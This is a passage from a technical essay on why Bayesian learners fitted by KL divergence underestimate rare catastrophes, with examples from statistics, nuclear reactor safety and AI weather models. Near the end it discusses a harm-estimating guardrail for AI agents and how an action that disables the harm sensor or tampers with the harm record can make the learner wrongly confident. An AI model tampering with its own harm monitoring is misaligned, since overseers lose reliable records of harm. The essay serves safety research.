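Statisticians more often make the opposite complaint, that KL divergence puts too much weight on the tails of a distribution (its rare and extreme values). Jewson, Smith and Holmes (2018) argue this in *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria*. If an event happens that a hypothesis gave zero probability, the hypothesis gets a log score of minus infinity, which no amount of good forecasting elsewhere can offset. Jewson repeats the point in the 2026 review and adds that removing a single outlier, or slightly changing a model's tails, can lead to very different inferences.

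Jewson and colleagues demonstrate this with 1,000 simulated data points. Each point had a 99 percent chance of coming from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a 1 percent chance of coming from one with mean 5 and standard deviation 5. They then fitted a single normal curve to the data. Ordinary Bayesian inference widened the curve to accommodate the outliers, so it fitted the rest of the data worse. Several methods that limit the influence of outliers fitted the majority better.

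The arithmetic is the same as in the catastrophe example, but the outliers are much more common than the catastrophe. The KL-closest normal curve has the same mean and variance as the data, so its standard deviation is 1.22. Compared with a curve that fits only the main group, it scores about 0.035 nats worse on a typical point from that group and about 8.2 nats better on a typical point from the outlying group. Weighted by how often each group occurs, the loss averages 0.035 nats and the gain averages 0.082, so the wider curve has the lower KL divergence.

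If the outlying group made up 1 in 100,000 of the data instead of 1 in 100, the average gain from widening the curve this much would be 0.000082 nats, far less than the loss. The KL-closest standard deviation would be 1.0002, so the outliers would barely affect the fit.

Both complaints are therefore correct. A single rare event can greatly reduce a hypothesis's log-likelihood, but the average reduction per observation is that amount multiplied by the event's frequency. Outliers that make up 1 percent of the data can dominate the fit, but a catastrophe that happens once in 100,000 observations usually can't. In a small sample, an event may also appear more often than its true frequency suggests. One catastrophe in the first 100 observations would give B a lead of about 9 nats, and it would take roughly 9,000 further ordinary observations to reverse that lead.

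Because of the infinite penalty, a hypothesis that gives the catastrophe a probability of exactly zero loses all its weight the first time one occurs, although there is a 37 percent chance that none occurs in 100,000 observations. A hypothesis that gives it a probability of 1 in a billion can survive ten catastrophes in the same period. Neural networks are generally like the second hypothesis. A language model, for example, calculates probabilities by exponentiating scores, so it never gives any word a probability of exactly zero.

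The disagreement is partly about what the forecasts are for. Jewson and colleagues are thinking of decisions such as choosing a medical treatment, where it may matter more to treat most patients correctly than to get extreme cases right. They favour measures such as total variation, the largest difference between any event's true probability and its probability under the hypothesis. If this difference is at most δ and utilities run from 0 to 1, acting on the hypothesis instead of the truth lowers expected utility by at most 2δ. Measured by total variation, hypothesis A's error about the catastrophe is only 0.00001.

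That is reasonable if a catastrophe is one bad outcome among many. If it is vastly worse than every other outcome, an error of 0.00001 in its probability may matter more than all the other errors together. Jewson and colleagues recommend KL divergence when tail behaviour is highly important, which is sensible advice among the measures they compare. But KL divergence may still give a rare harm too little weight for a safety decision. The alternatives they propose would mostly give it even less, which matters for later attempts to make Bayesian learning more robust.

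### Overestimates and underestimates

The log score might still favour caution. Machete (2012), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, proved that if two forecasts of a yes-or-no event miss its true probability by the same amount in opposite directions, the log score favours the one closer to 50 percent, which for a rare harm is the overestimate. The Brier score, which is based on squared errors, scores them equally.

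If the true probability is 1 in 100,000, an estimate of 1 in a million is too low by 0.000009, and its harm term is 0.000014 nats. An estimate of 0.000019 is too high by the same amount, but its harm term is 0.0000026 nats, less than a fifth as large.

But the comparison reverses when we measure errors by ratio. An estimate ten times too high has a harm term of 0.000067 nats, almost five times that of an estimate ten times too low. The gap is much wider when the estimates are off by a factor of 10,000. The harm term is then 0.105 nats per observation for an estimate of 1 in 10, and 0.000082 for an estimate of 1 in a billion. Overestimates have the larger term because they slightly lower the probability the model gives to every uneventful observation, and almost all observations are uneventful.

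In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) prove a general version of this result for a family of loss functions with an adjustable parameter α. Setting α to 0 gives squared error, up to a constant, and setting it to 1 gives exactly p · ln(p/q) − p + q, the harm term. When α is 1.5, overestimating and underestimating by the same factor give the same loss. The overestimate gives the larger loss when α is below 1.5, and the underestimate does when α is above it.

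When an estimate is off by a given factor, the loss is proportional to p raised to the power 2 − α. At α = 1, the same error about an event ten times rarer counts a tenth as much. For auditing catastrophic risks, Parulekar and Liu suggest values of α between 3 and 6, with extra weight for the rarest events. They designed the loss to grade estimates of events whose true probabilities are already known, so it can't replace Bayes' rule as it stands. But it shows how far the log score is from a measure that someone worried about catastrophes would choose.

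This asymmetry works against cautious hypotheses. Suppose two hypotheses fit the ordinary data equally well, but one overstates the probability of catastrophe by a factor of 10,000 and the other understates it by the same factor. The posterior will favour the one that understates it by about 0.105 nats per observation. After 100 observations, which will usually include no catastrophe, the odds in its favour will be more than 30,000 to 1.

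### Evidence from language models

Training a language model usually means adjusting a neural network to improve its average log score on text. Parulekar and Liu argue that this averaging leaves models prone to highly undesirable outputs on a small set of rare inputs. Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so checking whether such models also underestimate rare events is difficult.

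LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, got around this by creating an artificial language in which they could calculate the true probability of any sequence. They trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated the sentences it generated as the language. They then trained other networks on a million of the generated sentences and tested them on 500,000 new ones.

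The networks gave most of the new sequences too little probability. Some shortfall was inevitable, because the average shortfall in log probability is the KL divergence, which is positive for any imperfect model. The more informative finding is that the shortfall was larger for rarer sequences.

LeBrun and colleagues continued training the networks on fresh sequences, up to a total of 30 million, and the error shrank but levelled off before it disappeared. A network's estimates became almost exact for sequences that had appeared several times in its training data, even rare ones, but the problem remained for rare sequences that had not appeared there.

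LeBrun and colleagues made garbled versions of the test sequences by repeatedly swapping, deleting, inserting and replacing words. They found that the model gave many of these too much probability, and that the missing probability had not gone to common sequences. The model underestimated rare sequences that belonged to the language and overestimated rare ones that didn't. If harm forecasts behaved the same way, whether they were too low or too high would depend on which kind of rare sequence the harm resembled.

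The experiment shows that a model can do well on average log score while making large errors about rare events. It doesn't test what an exact Bayesian posterior would do, because the models were trained networks. Some were of the same type as the model that generated the language, so in principle they could have matched it perfectly. Their errors came from limited data and imperfect training rather than from a missing true hypothesis. GPT-2 models are also very small by current standards.

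*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) gives some reason to expect the problem to shrink slowly as models grow. It examines items that appear exactly once in the training data. When a distribution has a long tail of rare items, a larger dataset contains more examples of items already seen but also adds new ones that appear only once, so the probability of encountering such items falls slowly as the dataset grows. The calculation concerns single words, and extending it to rare ideas or situations assumes that these have a similarly long tail.

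*FreqBLiMP* (2026) measured the probabilities that newer models give to grammatical sentences containing common or rare words. After an adjustment for sentence length, every base model tested gave lower probabilities to sentences with rarer words. An accurate model would do the same, since such sentences are less common. Without the true probabilities, the result can't show whether the models set theirs too low.

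Measuring the true probability of a rare event takes many samples, even in an artificial setting. Parulekar and Liu study how often small networks of one to four layers choose a particular word when given random input. Their reference values come from about 4.3 billion random inputs. A word with a probability of 1 in a billion appears only about four times in that many inputs, so its reference value has a standard error of about 48 percent. Methods that search for inputs producing the word often find none and estimate its probability as zero.

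## How a fit to ordinary data fixes the estimate of the extremes

Hypotheses A and B each had a fixed harm probability, and the learner had no third hypothesis that combined A's ordinary forecasts with B's harm probability. If the learner could instead combine them freely, each hypothesis would pair a description of the ordinary data O with a separately chosen probability q of the harm H. If the true harm probability is p regardless of the ordinary data, q affects only the harm term of the KL divergence, which is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise.

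As long as q can equal p, the KL-closest hypothesis gets the harm probability exactly right, even if it describes the ordinary data poorly. It can be harm-blind only if, within the class, choosing the ordinary forecasts restricts the choice of harm probability.

The harm probability must also be adjustable separately for the action in question. In the earlier example, 1 observation in 1,000 involved an action with a 1 in 100 chance of disaster. Suppose the other observations carry no risk. If each hypothesis has a single harm probability q for all circumstances, the average harm term depends on the true probabilities only through their mean, so the best q is 1 in 100,000. That is the correct overall rate of disasters, but it understates the danger of the action a thousandfold.

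Most useful models link harm to ordinary events. A model of a river may use the same few numbers to forecast tomorrow's water level and the chance of a flood. When the model is right, this link lets common events inform the estimate of a rare one. In *Reliability Study*, Eide, Beck and colleagues (1998) analysed the automatic shutdown systems of US nuclear reactors built by Westinghouse. From 1984 to 1995, these systems did not fail completely in any of 5,107 demands, counting both unplanned shutdowns and tests. From that record alone, the researchers estimated a failure probability of 9.8 × 10⁻⁵ per demand, which they considered too high. A model that calculated the system's failures from the much more common failures of its parts gave 2.2 × 10⁻⁵. The second estimate uses more evidence, but its accuracy depends on the model's assumptions about how the parts fail together.

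### Matching averages and nothing else

The normal (Gaussian) model is a simple example of the tie. It has two adjustable numbers, a mean c and a standard deviation σ. Let the truth be any distribution with a finite mean m and standard deviation s. The average of (x − c)² over data from the truth is s² + (m − c)², so

KL(truth ‖ normal) = constant + ln σ + [s² + (m − c)²] / (2σ²),

where the constant does not depend on c or σ. Whatever σ is, the best choice of c is m. With c equal to m, the derivative with respect to σ is 1/σ − s²/σ³, which is zero when σ equals s. The KL-closest normal curve therefore has the true mean and standard deviation, and no other feature of the truth affects it.

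The same holds for the other exponential models, also called exponential families. *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026) contains a short proof. Each hypothesis has the form exp[θ · T(x) − A(θ)], where T(x) is a list of features of the observation, θ is a list of adjustable weights, and A(θ) makes the probabilities sum to one. The KL divergence is then

KL(truth ‖ θ) = constant + A(θ) − θ · (average of T under the truth).

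The derivative of A(θ) is the average of T under the hypothesis, so the derivative of the whole expression is zero when the two averages are equal. Because A is convex, this point is the minimum.

For the normal model, the features are x and x². With several variables, they also include the product of each pair (*Gaussian Probabilities and Expectation Propagation*, 2011). The fitted model then reproduces every covariance, which measures how strongly two variables move together in a straight line. But two variables can have zero covariance and still tend to take extreme values at the same time.

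If one of the features is a yes-or-no record of the harm, its average is the harm probability, and the fit gets it right, as in the earlier case of the free parameter. If no feature records the harm, the fitted harm probability follows from the averages of the other features. Infinitely many distributions usually share any finite set of averages, as *On Minimum Divergence for Distribution Reconstruction* (Bec, Le Corre and Garivier, 2026) points out, so those averages are a weak basis for estimating the harm probability.

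Bec and colleagues also review an identity that shows what happens to the other hypotheses in the family:

KL(truth ‖ θ) = KL(truth ‖ closest) + KL(closest ‖ θ).

The first term on the right is the same for every θ, so the second term is the excess divergence of θ. This excess depends on the truth only through the matched averages. A normal curve therefore loses weight at the same average rate as it would if the fitted curve were true, even if the real data have far more extreme values. Bec and colleagues' main theorem is that KL divergence is essentially the only smooth member of a broad family of divergences for which the closest hypothesis always matches the chosen averages.

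### How far wrong the tails can be

Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, use the normal model to show how this affects the estimated probability of a rare event. Their paper is mainly about how small changes to a model can overturn its conclusions, but this example depends only on how the model fits the data. With enough data, the learner uses the normal curve with the true mean and standard deviation to answer every question, including those whose answers depend on more than these two numbers.

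The fitted curve gives a probability of 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ that an observation falls at least six standard deviations from the mean. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance, guarantees only that this probability is at most 1/6², or about 0.028. A distribution reaches that limit if it has 35/36 of its probability at the mean and 1/72 at six standard deviations on each side. If the true distribution has this form, the true probability is about 14 million times the estimate.

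Owhadi and colleagues call this comparison "almost perversely extreme", because even a moderate sample would show that the data were not normal. They think a more plausible case is a distribution that looks normal in the middle but has much fatter tails.

A milder example is the Student-t distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than the normal. Suppose the true distribution is a Student-t with 5 degrees of freedom (fewer degrees mean heavier tails), rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. The KL-closest normal curve also has a standard deviation of 1, and its divergence from the truth is 0.047 nats. The table compares the two distributions' probabilities of an observation at least a given distance from the mean, in either direction.

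| Distance from the mean (standard deviations) | True probability | Probability under the fitted normal curve | True probability ÷ fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.253 | 0.317 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.049 | 0.046 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.0027 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 0.0036 | 0.000063 | 56 |
| 5 | 0.0013 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 2,300 |
| 6 | 0.00057 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 290,000 |

The fitted curve nearly matches the true one at two standard deviations, so it is adequate for forecasting a 95 percent range. At six standard deviations, it gives a probability of 1 in 500 million for an event that actually happens about once in 1,700 observations.

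A normal curve could give the six-unit event its true probability if its standard deviation were 1.74. By the identity above, however, its excess divergence would be

ln 1.74 + 1/(2 × 1.74²) − 1/2 = 0.22 nats per observation.

After 100 typical observations, the odds would favor the fitted curve over this cautious hypothesis by more than 3 billion to 1. The cautious hypothesis would be right about the extremes but would assign too much probability to moderately large values, and the learner sees many more ordinary values than extreme ones.

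The misfit would be easy to find. If the learner's class included the true distribution as well as the normal curves, 200 observations would typically favour the true distribution by odds of about 12,000 to 1. Plotting a few thousand observations might also reveal the misfit. But a learner whose class contains only normal curves can't detect it, because its posterior depends on the data only through the number of observations, their sum and the sum of their squares. Two data sets that agree on those three numbers produce the same posterior, even if only one of them contains an extreme value.

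Extreme values affect the sum of squares only slightly. Suppose that 1,000 observations have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the next observation is 6. The fitted standard deviation rises to 1.017. Even after this observation, the best-fitting normal curve gives another value at least that far from the mean a probability of only 3.7 in a billion, up from 2.0 in a billion.

Detection is harder when the extremes come from a small separate group. Owhadi and colleagues suggest it may also be harder for realistic fat tails. In the earlier outlier example, if the outlying group makes up 1 in 100,000 of the data, a value of at least 6 in either direction has a probability of about 2 in a billion under the fitted curve. The true probability is about 4 in a million, roughly 2,200 times higher. A sample of 10,000 observations has a 90 percent chance of containing no member of the outlying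 group, in which case the data would look normal because every observation came from a normal distribution.

### Safeguards that fail together

A model can also get every single variable right and still misjudge a catastrophe that requires several things to go wrong at once. This happens when the hypotheses all treat the variables as independent. Let the truth be a joint distribution p over variables x₁, …, xₖ, and let pᵢ be the true distribution of xᵢ on its own. An independent hypothesis multiplies separate distributions q₁, …, qₖ. Its log ratio with the truth splits into two parts:

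ln [ p / (q₁ ⋯ qₖ) ] = ln [ p / (p₁ ⋯ pₖ) ] + Σ ln (pᵢ / qᵢ).

Each term in the sum depends on only one variable, so averaging it over the joint truth is the same as averaging it over pᵢ. Hence

KL(truth ‖ hypothesis) = KL(p ‖ p₁ ⋯ pₖ) + Σ KL(pᵢ ‖ qᵢ).

The first term measures how strongly the variables depend on each other, and no choice of q₁, …, qₖ can change it. The sum is zero when every qᵢ equals pᵢ and positive otherwise. The KL-closest independent model is therefore the product of the single-variable distributions p₁, …, pₖ.

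Suppose that two safeguards each fail in 1 percent of emergencies, and that both fail in 0.5 percent.

| Outcome | True probability | Closest independent model |
|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| Only the first fails | 0.5% | 0.99% |
| Only the second fails | 0.5% | 0.99% |
| Neither fails | 98.5% | 98.01% |

The model underestimates the probability of joint failure 50-fold, which lowers its average log score by 0.018 nats per emergency. A guardrail with a limit of 1 in 1,000 would accept the model's estimate, although the true probability is five times the limit. Checking either safeguard's record on its own against the model would not reveal the error, because the model has each failure rate exactly right.

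An independent model with each failure rate set to 7.1 percent (the square root of 0.5 percent) would match the true probability of joint failure. But it would overstate every individual failure rate sevenfold, and its excess divergence would be 0.086 nats. After 100 emergencies, the typical odds against it would be about 5,500 to 1.

Adding safeguards makes the error larger. Suppose three safeguards each fail in 1 percent of emergencies, and a shared fault disables all three in 0.5 percent. The independent model gives a triple failure a probability of 1 in a million, which is too low by a factor of at least 5,000.

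Engineers call failures of this kind common-cause failures. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, lists ways in which two supposedly separate barriers may depend on the same thing, such as a sensor, a power supply or a maintenance procedure. Let q_cc be the probability that a common cause defeats both barriers, and let q₁ and q₂ be their failure probabilities when no common cause is present. Then

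P(both fail) = q_cc + (1 − q_cc) · q₁ · q₂.

When q₁ and q₂ are small, their product is much smaller, so even an unlikely common cause can produce most of the joint failures. In the two-safeguard example, accounting for the joint failures gives a q_cc of 0.497 percent and a q₁ and q₂ of 0.505 percent each. About 99.5 percent of the joint failures come from the common cause, and the rest are coincidences.

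### Reactor shutdown systems

The nuclear industry had a long dispute over this problem. Reactors need a system that inserts control rods to stop the chain reaction when something goes wrong, and designers duplicate its parts so that one failure won't disable it. In *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Wellock (2021) reports that E. P. Epler, a consultant to the US regulator's reactor safety committee, argued in 1969 that these systems failed about once in 1,000 demands. He allowed for causes that could disable several duplicate parts at once, such as electrical fires and manufacturing defects. One such defect had already disabled shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany.

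General Electric, which built reactors, put the probability of such a failure at less than 1 in 400 trillion. Other experts in the United States, Canada and Britain estimated between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. Wellock's history does not give General Electric's calculation, but the company probably reached so small a number by multiplying failure probabilities as if the failures were independent. For example, five independent safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 demands would all fail together once in a quadrillion demands.

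In February 1983, both circuit breakers that should have cut power to the control rods failed to open at the Salem 1 reactor in New Jersey. Opening either one would have been enough. According to *Issue 75*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), improper maintenance had caused excessive wear on both breakers' relays. In a letter to Senator Joseph Biden, the NRC (1983) wrote that the failure posed no serious threat to the public because operators had shut the reactor down by hand and it was running at low power.

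The breakers failed twice, on 22 and 25 February. The first time, an operator ordered a manual shutdown within seconds of the automatic signal. Staff wrongly concluded that the automatic system had worked, and they restarted the reactor.

Eide and colleagues quote figures from regulatory documents that show how misleading it would have been to assume these breakers failed independently. Data up to 1982 gave a failure probability of 0.004 for a single breaker. If the two had failed independently, they would have failed together once in 62,500 demands. The probability in a 1983 regulatory paper was 1 in 5,000 for breakers that, like Salem's, had no automatic backup coil. The estimate that assumes independence is too low by a factor of about 12.

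The gaps are larger in the estimates for 1984 to 1995, after improvements to the breakers and their maintenance. In the table, the coils are two devices that can each open a breaker, and the driver card passes the shutdown signal to the breaker. The third column gives the figure that a posterior over independent models would converge to.

| Component (one per breaker or signal path) | Probability that one fails | Probability that both fail, if independent | Estimate of the probability that both fail | Underestimate |
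|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shunt trip coil | 5.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 62-fold |
| Undervoltage coil | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 9.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 155-fold |
| Undervoltage driver card | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 87-fold |

The joint estimates are much less certain than the individual ones. They combine one observed joint failure for each type of coil, and none for the driver cards, with a prior based on joint failures across the whole shutdown system. Both driver cards at one plant failed together in 1989, but the study left this event out of its main calculation because maintenance had caused it during a shutdown and staff found it before restarting the reactor.

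Eide and colleagues attribute about 95 percent of the whole system's estimated failure probability, 2.2 × 10⁻⁵, to common causes. Independent failures alone would give a probability of about 1 in a million.

A similar mistake may have contributed to the financial crisis of 2008. Rating agencies gave high ratings to securities that were backed by pools of debt and were safe only if few of the debts defaulted together. *Credit Rating Crisis 2009* presents evidence, which it calls anecdotal, that a main cause of the rating failures was reliance on models that ignored how defaults across the economy are correlated. It also finds some evidence that issuers shopped around for favourable ratings, which a better model would not have prevented.

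Nuclear engineers now give joint failures their own parameters, so that data on individual components no longer fix the estimate of joint failures. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) describes a model with one parameter for a component's total failure rate and others for the share of failures that involve several components at once. The closest hypothesis can then match both the total rate and the shares. However, there are usually plenty of data about individual components but very little about joint failures, so US researchers pool records from many plants. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) reports estimates based on data collected through 2020.

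### When the fitted model overstates the harm

The same fits can also make harm look too likely. If a quantity has hard limits, the normal curve still gives some probability to values beyond them. For a quantity spread evenly between two limits, the limits lie 1.73 standard deviations from the mean, and the fitted curve puts 8.3 percent of its probability outside them.

Whether the model underestimates or overestimates the risk also depends on which outcomes count as harmful. With the Student-t truth, the fitted curve underestimates the probability of deviations of six standard deviations but overestimates the probability of deviations of one, because the true distribution has more probability both near the centre and in the tails. The independent model underestimates the chance that both safeguards fail but overestimates the chance that at least one does, giving 1.99 percent when the true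 probability is 1.5 percent. It would also overestimate the chance of joint failure if one safeguard's failure made the other's less likely. If the two never failed together, for example, the model would still give joint failure a probability of 0.01 percent.

For rare catastrophes, however, the fitted model has much more room to underestimate the probability than to overestimate it. Once the mean and standard deviation are fixed, the true probability of a six-standard-deviation event can range from 0 to 0.028, and the fitted normal curve gives 0.000000002. Once each safeguard's failure rate is fixed at 1 percent, the true probability of a joint failure can range from 0 to 1 percent, and the independent model gives 0.01 percent. If the event is actually impossible, either estimate is infinitely too high as a ratio, but both are below 1 in 1,000, so a guardrail with that limit would not block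 an action because of them. An underestimate could lead the guardrail to allow an action whose true risk was 10 or even 28 times its limit.

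## Harms that never appear in the data

In the examples so far, the learner would eventually see the harm. A catastrophe with a probability of 1 in 100,000 adds a little to the KL divergence, but a harm that can't appear in the learner's data adds nothing. The divergence is an average over the observations the learner receives, so hypotheses that differ only about something outside those observations have the same divergence. The harm estimate then depends on the prior and on how the hypothesis class links the harm to what the learner observes.

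A harm can be missing from the data because nobody records it, because the learner has never encountered the situation that causes it, because the agent avoids that situation, or because the harm would have destroyed the record.

### Harm that nobody records

Some harms leave no visible trace. For example, a software patch might leak private data without anyone noticing. The framework that Bengio and colleagues set out in 2024 can cover such harms because it doesn't require harm to be one of the observations. A separate rule can determine whether a predicted outcome is harmful. The rule might come from a language model that encodes human preferences, though the researchers note that it may be unreliable.

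In the earlier example, hypotheses A and B put the probability of the catastrophe at 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, and the second figure is the true one. If A and B make identical forecasts of everything the learner observes, and the catastrophe leaves no sign, their odds never change. With equal prior weights, the average harm probability stays at 1 in 200,000, half the true figure. If B has a prior weight of 1 in 1,000, the average stays at 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, about 900 times too low.

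A tie leaves the cautious hypothesis with some weight, but only if the tie is exact. In the original example, B fitted the ordinary data slightly worse than A. If nobody records the catastrophe, nothing offsets that difference, so B's weight shrinks toward zero.

Bengio and colleagues also consider a learner whose data include a record of harm, made by a process that can fail. Under one hypothesis, τ*, the entry H = 1 means that harm has occurred, while under another, τ†, it means that the process has registered a harm. As long as the process works, the two hypotheses make the same forecasts, so even a long and perfectly accurate record leaves their odds at the prior odds.

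The first failure counts as evidence against τ*. Suppose an action disables the harm sensor and then injures someone. τ* gives a 99 percent probability that a harm entry will appear, and τ† gives a 99 percent probability that none will. No entry appears, so the odds shift toward τ† by a factor of 99, and the learner becomes more confident that such actions are harmless.

Bengio and colleagues' credible set offers some protection before that happens. A hypothesis is in the set if its posterior weight is at least a fraction α of the total weight of itself and all the hypotheses ranked above it. The guardrail uses the highest harm probability in the set. If α is small enough, both τ* and τ† will very probably stay in the set until the first recording failure. If τ* also treats tampering with the record as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper. The record then stays intact,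 and the guardrail can block the next attempt for the same reason.

How small α must be depends on the prior. If τ* and τ† are the only hypotheses and the prior favours τ† by 999 to 1, α can be at most 0.001. The guardrail also can't stop a sensor from breaking by itself, and one such accident may push τ* out of the set. A slightly larger ordinary misfit may also push it out, as with hypothesis B.

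### Situations outside the sampled range

A learner may record every harm correctly and still have to judge an action unlike any in its data. When every hypothesis is false, the KL-closest one depends on which situations the data cover. Shimodaira (2000) analysed this problem in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. "Covariate shift" means that the mix of inputs changes while the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same.

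With a correct model, the best parameter does not depend on the mix of inputs. The true parameter has a KL divergence of zero at every input, the lowest possible, so it is also best for every mix of inputs (Tian, 2024, *Lecture 3*). A misspecified model may have no parameter that is best at every input. Its fit is then a compromise, and the most common inputs influence it most.

Let x be the size of an action, and suppose the damage y follows a normal distribution with mean x² and standard deviation 1. The learner knows the standard deviation but assumes that the mean is a straight line, a + bx. The divergence at a given x is (x² − a − bx)²/2, so the KL-closest hypothesis is the least-squares line for the sampled inputs. If these are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then

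b = Cov(x, x²) / Var(x) = (1/12) / (1/12) = 1 and a = 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6.

If they are spread evenly between 1 and 2, the same calculation gives b = 3 and a = −13/6. The table shows what each line predicts elsewhere, with damage above 8 counted as harm.

| Inputs in the data | KL-closest line | Average divergence (nats) | Mean damage at x = 0 (truth: 0) | Mean damage at x = 2 (truth: 4) | Mean damage at x = 3 (truth: 9) | Probability of harm at x = 3 (truth: 84%) |
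|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | x − 1/6 | 0.0028 | −0.17 | 1.83 | 2.83 | 1 in 8 million |
| 1 to 2 | 3x − 13/6 | 0.0028 | −2.17 | 3.83 | 6.83 | 12% |

Each line is off by at most 0.17 within its own range. Outside its range, the first line is too low by 2.17 at x = 2 and by 6.17 at x = 3. The second is too low by 2.17 at both x = 0 and x = 3. The lines fit their own data equally well, but the probabilities of harm they give at x = 3 differ by a factor of about a million.

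More data from the same range won't change either line. If the learner moves on to inputs between 1 and 2, it will abandon the first line quickly, because that line's excess divergence there is 2/3 of a nat per observation. After 100 observations, the odds against it are about 10²⁹ to 1. But the learner will then adopt the second line, which still badly underestimates the harm at x = 3.

Shimodaira's remedy is to weight each observation's log-likelihood by how common its input will be in use, divided by how common it is in the data. This pulls the fit toward inputs that are more common in use than in the data. But it needs at least a few observations of those inputs, and here there are none at x = 3.

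Adding the true curve to the class would not be enough to settle the prediction at x = 3 if the class also contained a curve that equals x² up to x = 2 and then levels off. Data from either range would fit both curves equally well, so the prediction would depend on how much weight the prior gave each.

### Situations the agent avoids

An agent's actions partly determine the data it learns from. Bengio and colleagues treat each hypothesis as a description of both the world and the agent's past policy. They point out that a hypothesis gives transition probabilities only for state-action pairs to which it assigns non-zero probability. Errors about an action add little to the KL divergence if the agent rarely takes that action, and nothing if it never does.

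A delivery robot that always slows down on ice may hardly ever crash in 100,000 trips. One hypothesis might put the risk of driving fast on ice at one crash in 50 trips, and another at one in 50 million. Both fit the record equally well, because the robot has never driven fast on ice. If each hypothesis instead has a single crash rate for icy roads at any speed, the data will favour the low rate that careful driving produced. Underestimating the risk of driving fast does no damage until something, such as a tighter delivery schedule, changes how the robot drives.

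A guardrail also keeps an agent out of certain situations, but the errors this leaves uncorrected are mostly overestimates of risk. The guardrail blocks an action whose estimated risk is too high, so the learner never finds out that the action is safe. If the estimate is too low, the agent takes the action, and any recorded harms become evidence, though perhaps only weak evidence. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem, because a simple hypothesis may fit any amount of data and still treat harmless actions as harmful. One solution they suggest is a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour.

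A mentor could show that some blocked actions are safe. But a careful mentor also avoids dangerous situations, so the demonstrations would provide little evidence of how dangerous those situations are. An underestimate of harm can go uncorrected when something other than the estimate, such as a mentor's habits or a human supervisor, has kept the agent away from danger. The underestimate becomes dangerous when that protection ends. Deliberately trying risky actions would provide the missing data, but it would risk the harm that the guardrail is meant to prevent.

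### Catastrophes that would have ended the record

No human record could include a past event that wiped out humanity. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in 2010 that this makes history a biased guide to the risk of such events, an effect they called the "anthropic shadow". In a simple version of their model, a disaster happens with probability P and, if it happens, kills all potential observers with probability Q. Among the worlds that still have observers, the fraction with the disaster in their past is

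P(1 − Q) / (1 − PQ).

If P is 10 percent and Q is 90 percent, this fraction is 1.1 percent. Survivors who estimated the risk from how often such disasters appear in the records of surviving worlds would put it at about a ninth of its true value. As Q approaches 1, the fraction approaches zero, whatever P is.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas later disputed that this is a bias, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. The answer depends largely on whether survival itself counts as evidence. If it does, the relevant probabilities are P(1 − Q) for surviving with the disaster in the record and 1 − P for surviving without it. When we compare two values of P and hold Q fixed, the factor 1 − Q cancels. The odds are then the same as if the disaster had posed no threat to the observers, so the ordinary estimate needs no correction.

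To see why survival might matter, suppose that half of a large number of planets have a 50 percent chance of extinction each century, and the other half have a 1 percent chance. After ten centuries, about 1 in 1,000 of the dangerous planets and 90 percent of the safer ones still have inhabitants. A randomly chosen surviving planet is over 900 times more likely to be a safer one than a dangerous one. But someone who assumes survival before looking at the record learns nothing from the absence of extinctions, because every hypothesis makes that absence certain once survival is assumed.

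A single catastrophe was strong evidence for hypothesis B over hypothesis A when the learner could survive it. If the catastrophe ends the record, no surviving learner sees that evidence. Suppose B is true. About 37 percent of learners survive 100,000 observations. Each survivor's uneventful record shifts the odds toward A by 1 nat if the learner counts survival as evidence, and not at all if the learner takes survival for granted. On either view, the absence of a catastrophe can't raise the odds of B. That would take other evidence, such as near misses or, for asteroid impacts, craters on the Moon.

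### AI weather models and storms they have never seen

Weather forecasting gives some evidence about how learned models handle extremes missing from their data. AI weather models are neural networks that learn from decades of past weather instead of solving the equations of atmospheric physics. Their training usually minimises squared error or a probabilistic score other than the log score, and they aren't exact Bayesian posteriors, so their failures don't test Berk's theorem. Their forecasts can still show whether models that predict ordinary weather well also predict unseen extremes well.

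In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this with FourCastNet, an AI weather model. They trained one version without any sample in which sea-level pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed a quarter of the data, including nearly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5. They trained a second version on a dataset of the same size that kept the strong storms and left out other samples at random. They then tested both versions on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

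The two versions were about equally accurate on global weather, tropical weather and weaker cyclones. But the pressure in a Category 5 cyclone falls below 970 hPa, and forecasts from the version trained without strong storms barely went below 980. When it started from a storm stronger than any tropical cyclone in its training data, this version predicted that the storm would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all of the comparison version's forecasts reached Category 5 strength. Every forecast from the version trained without strong storms stayed above 980 hPa for all five days, and nothing in those forecasts indicated a problem.

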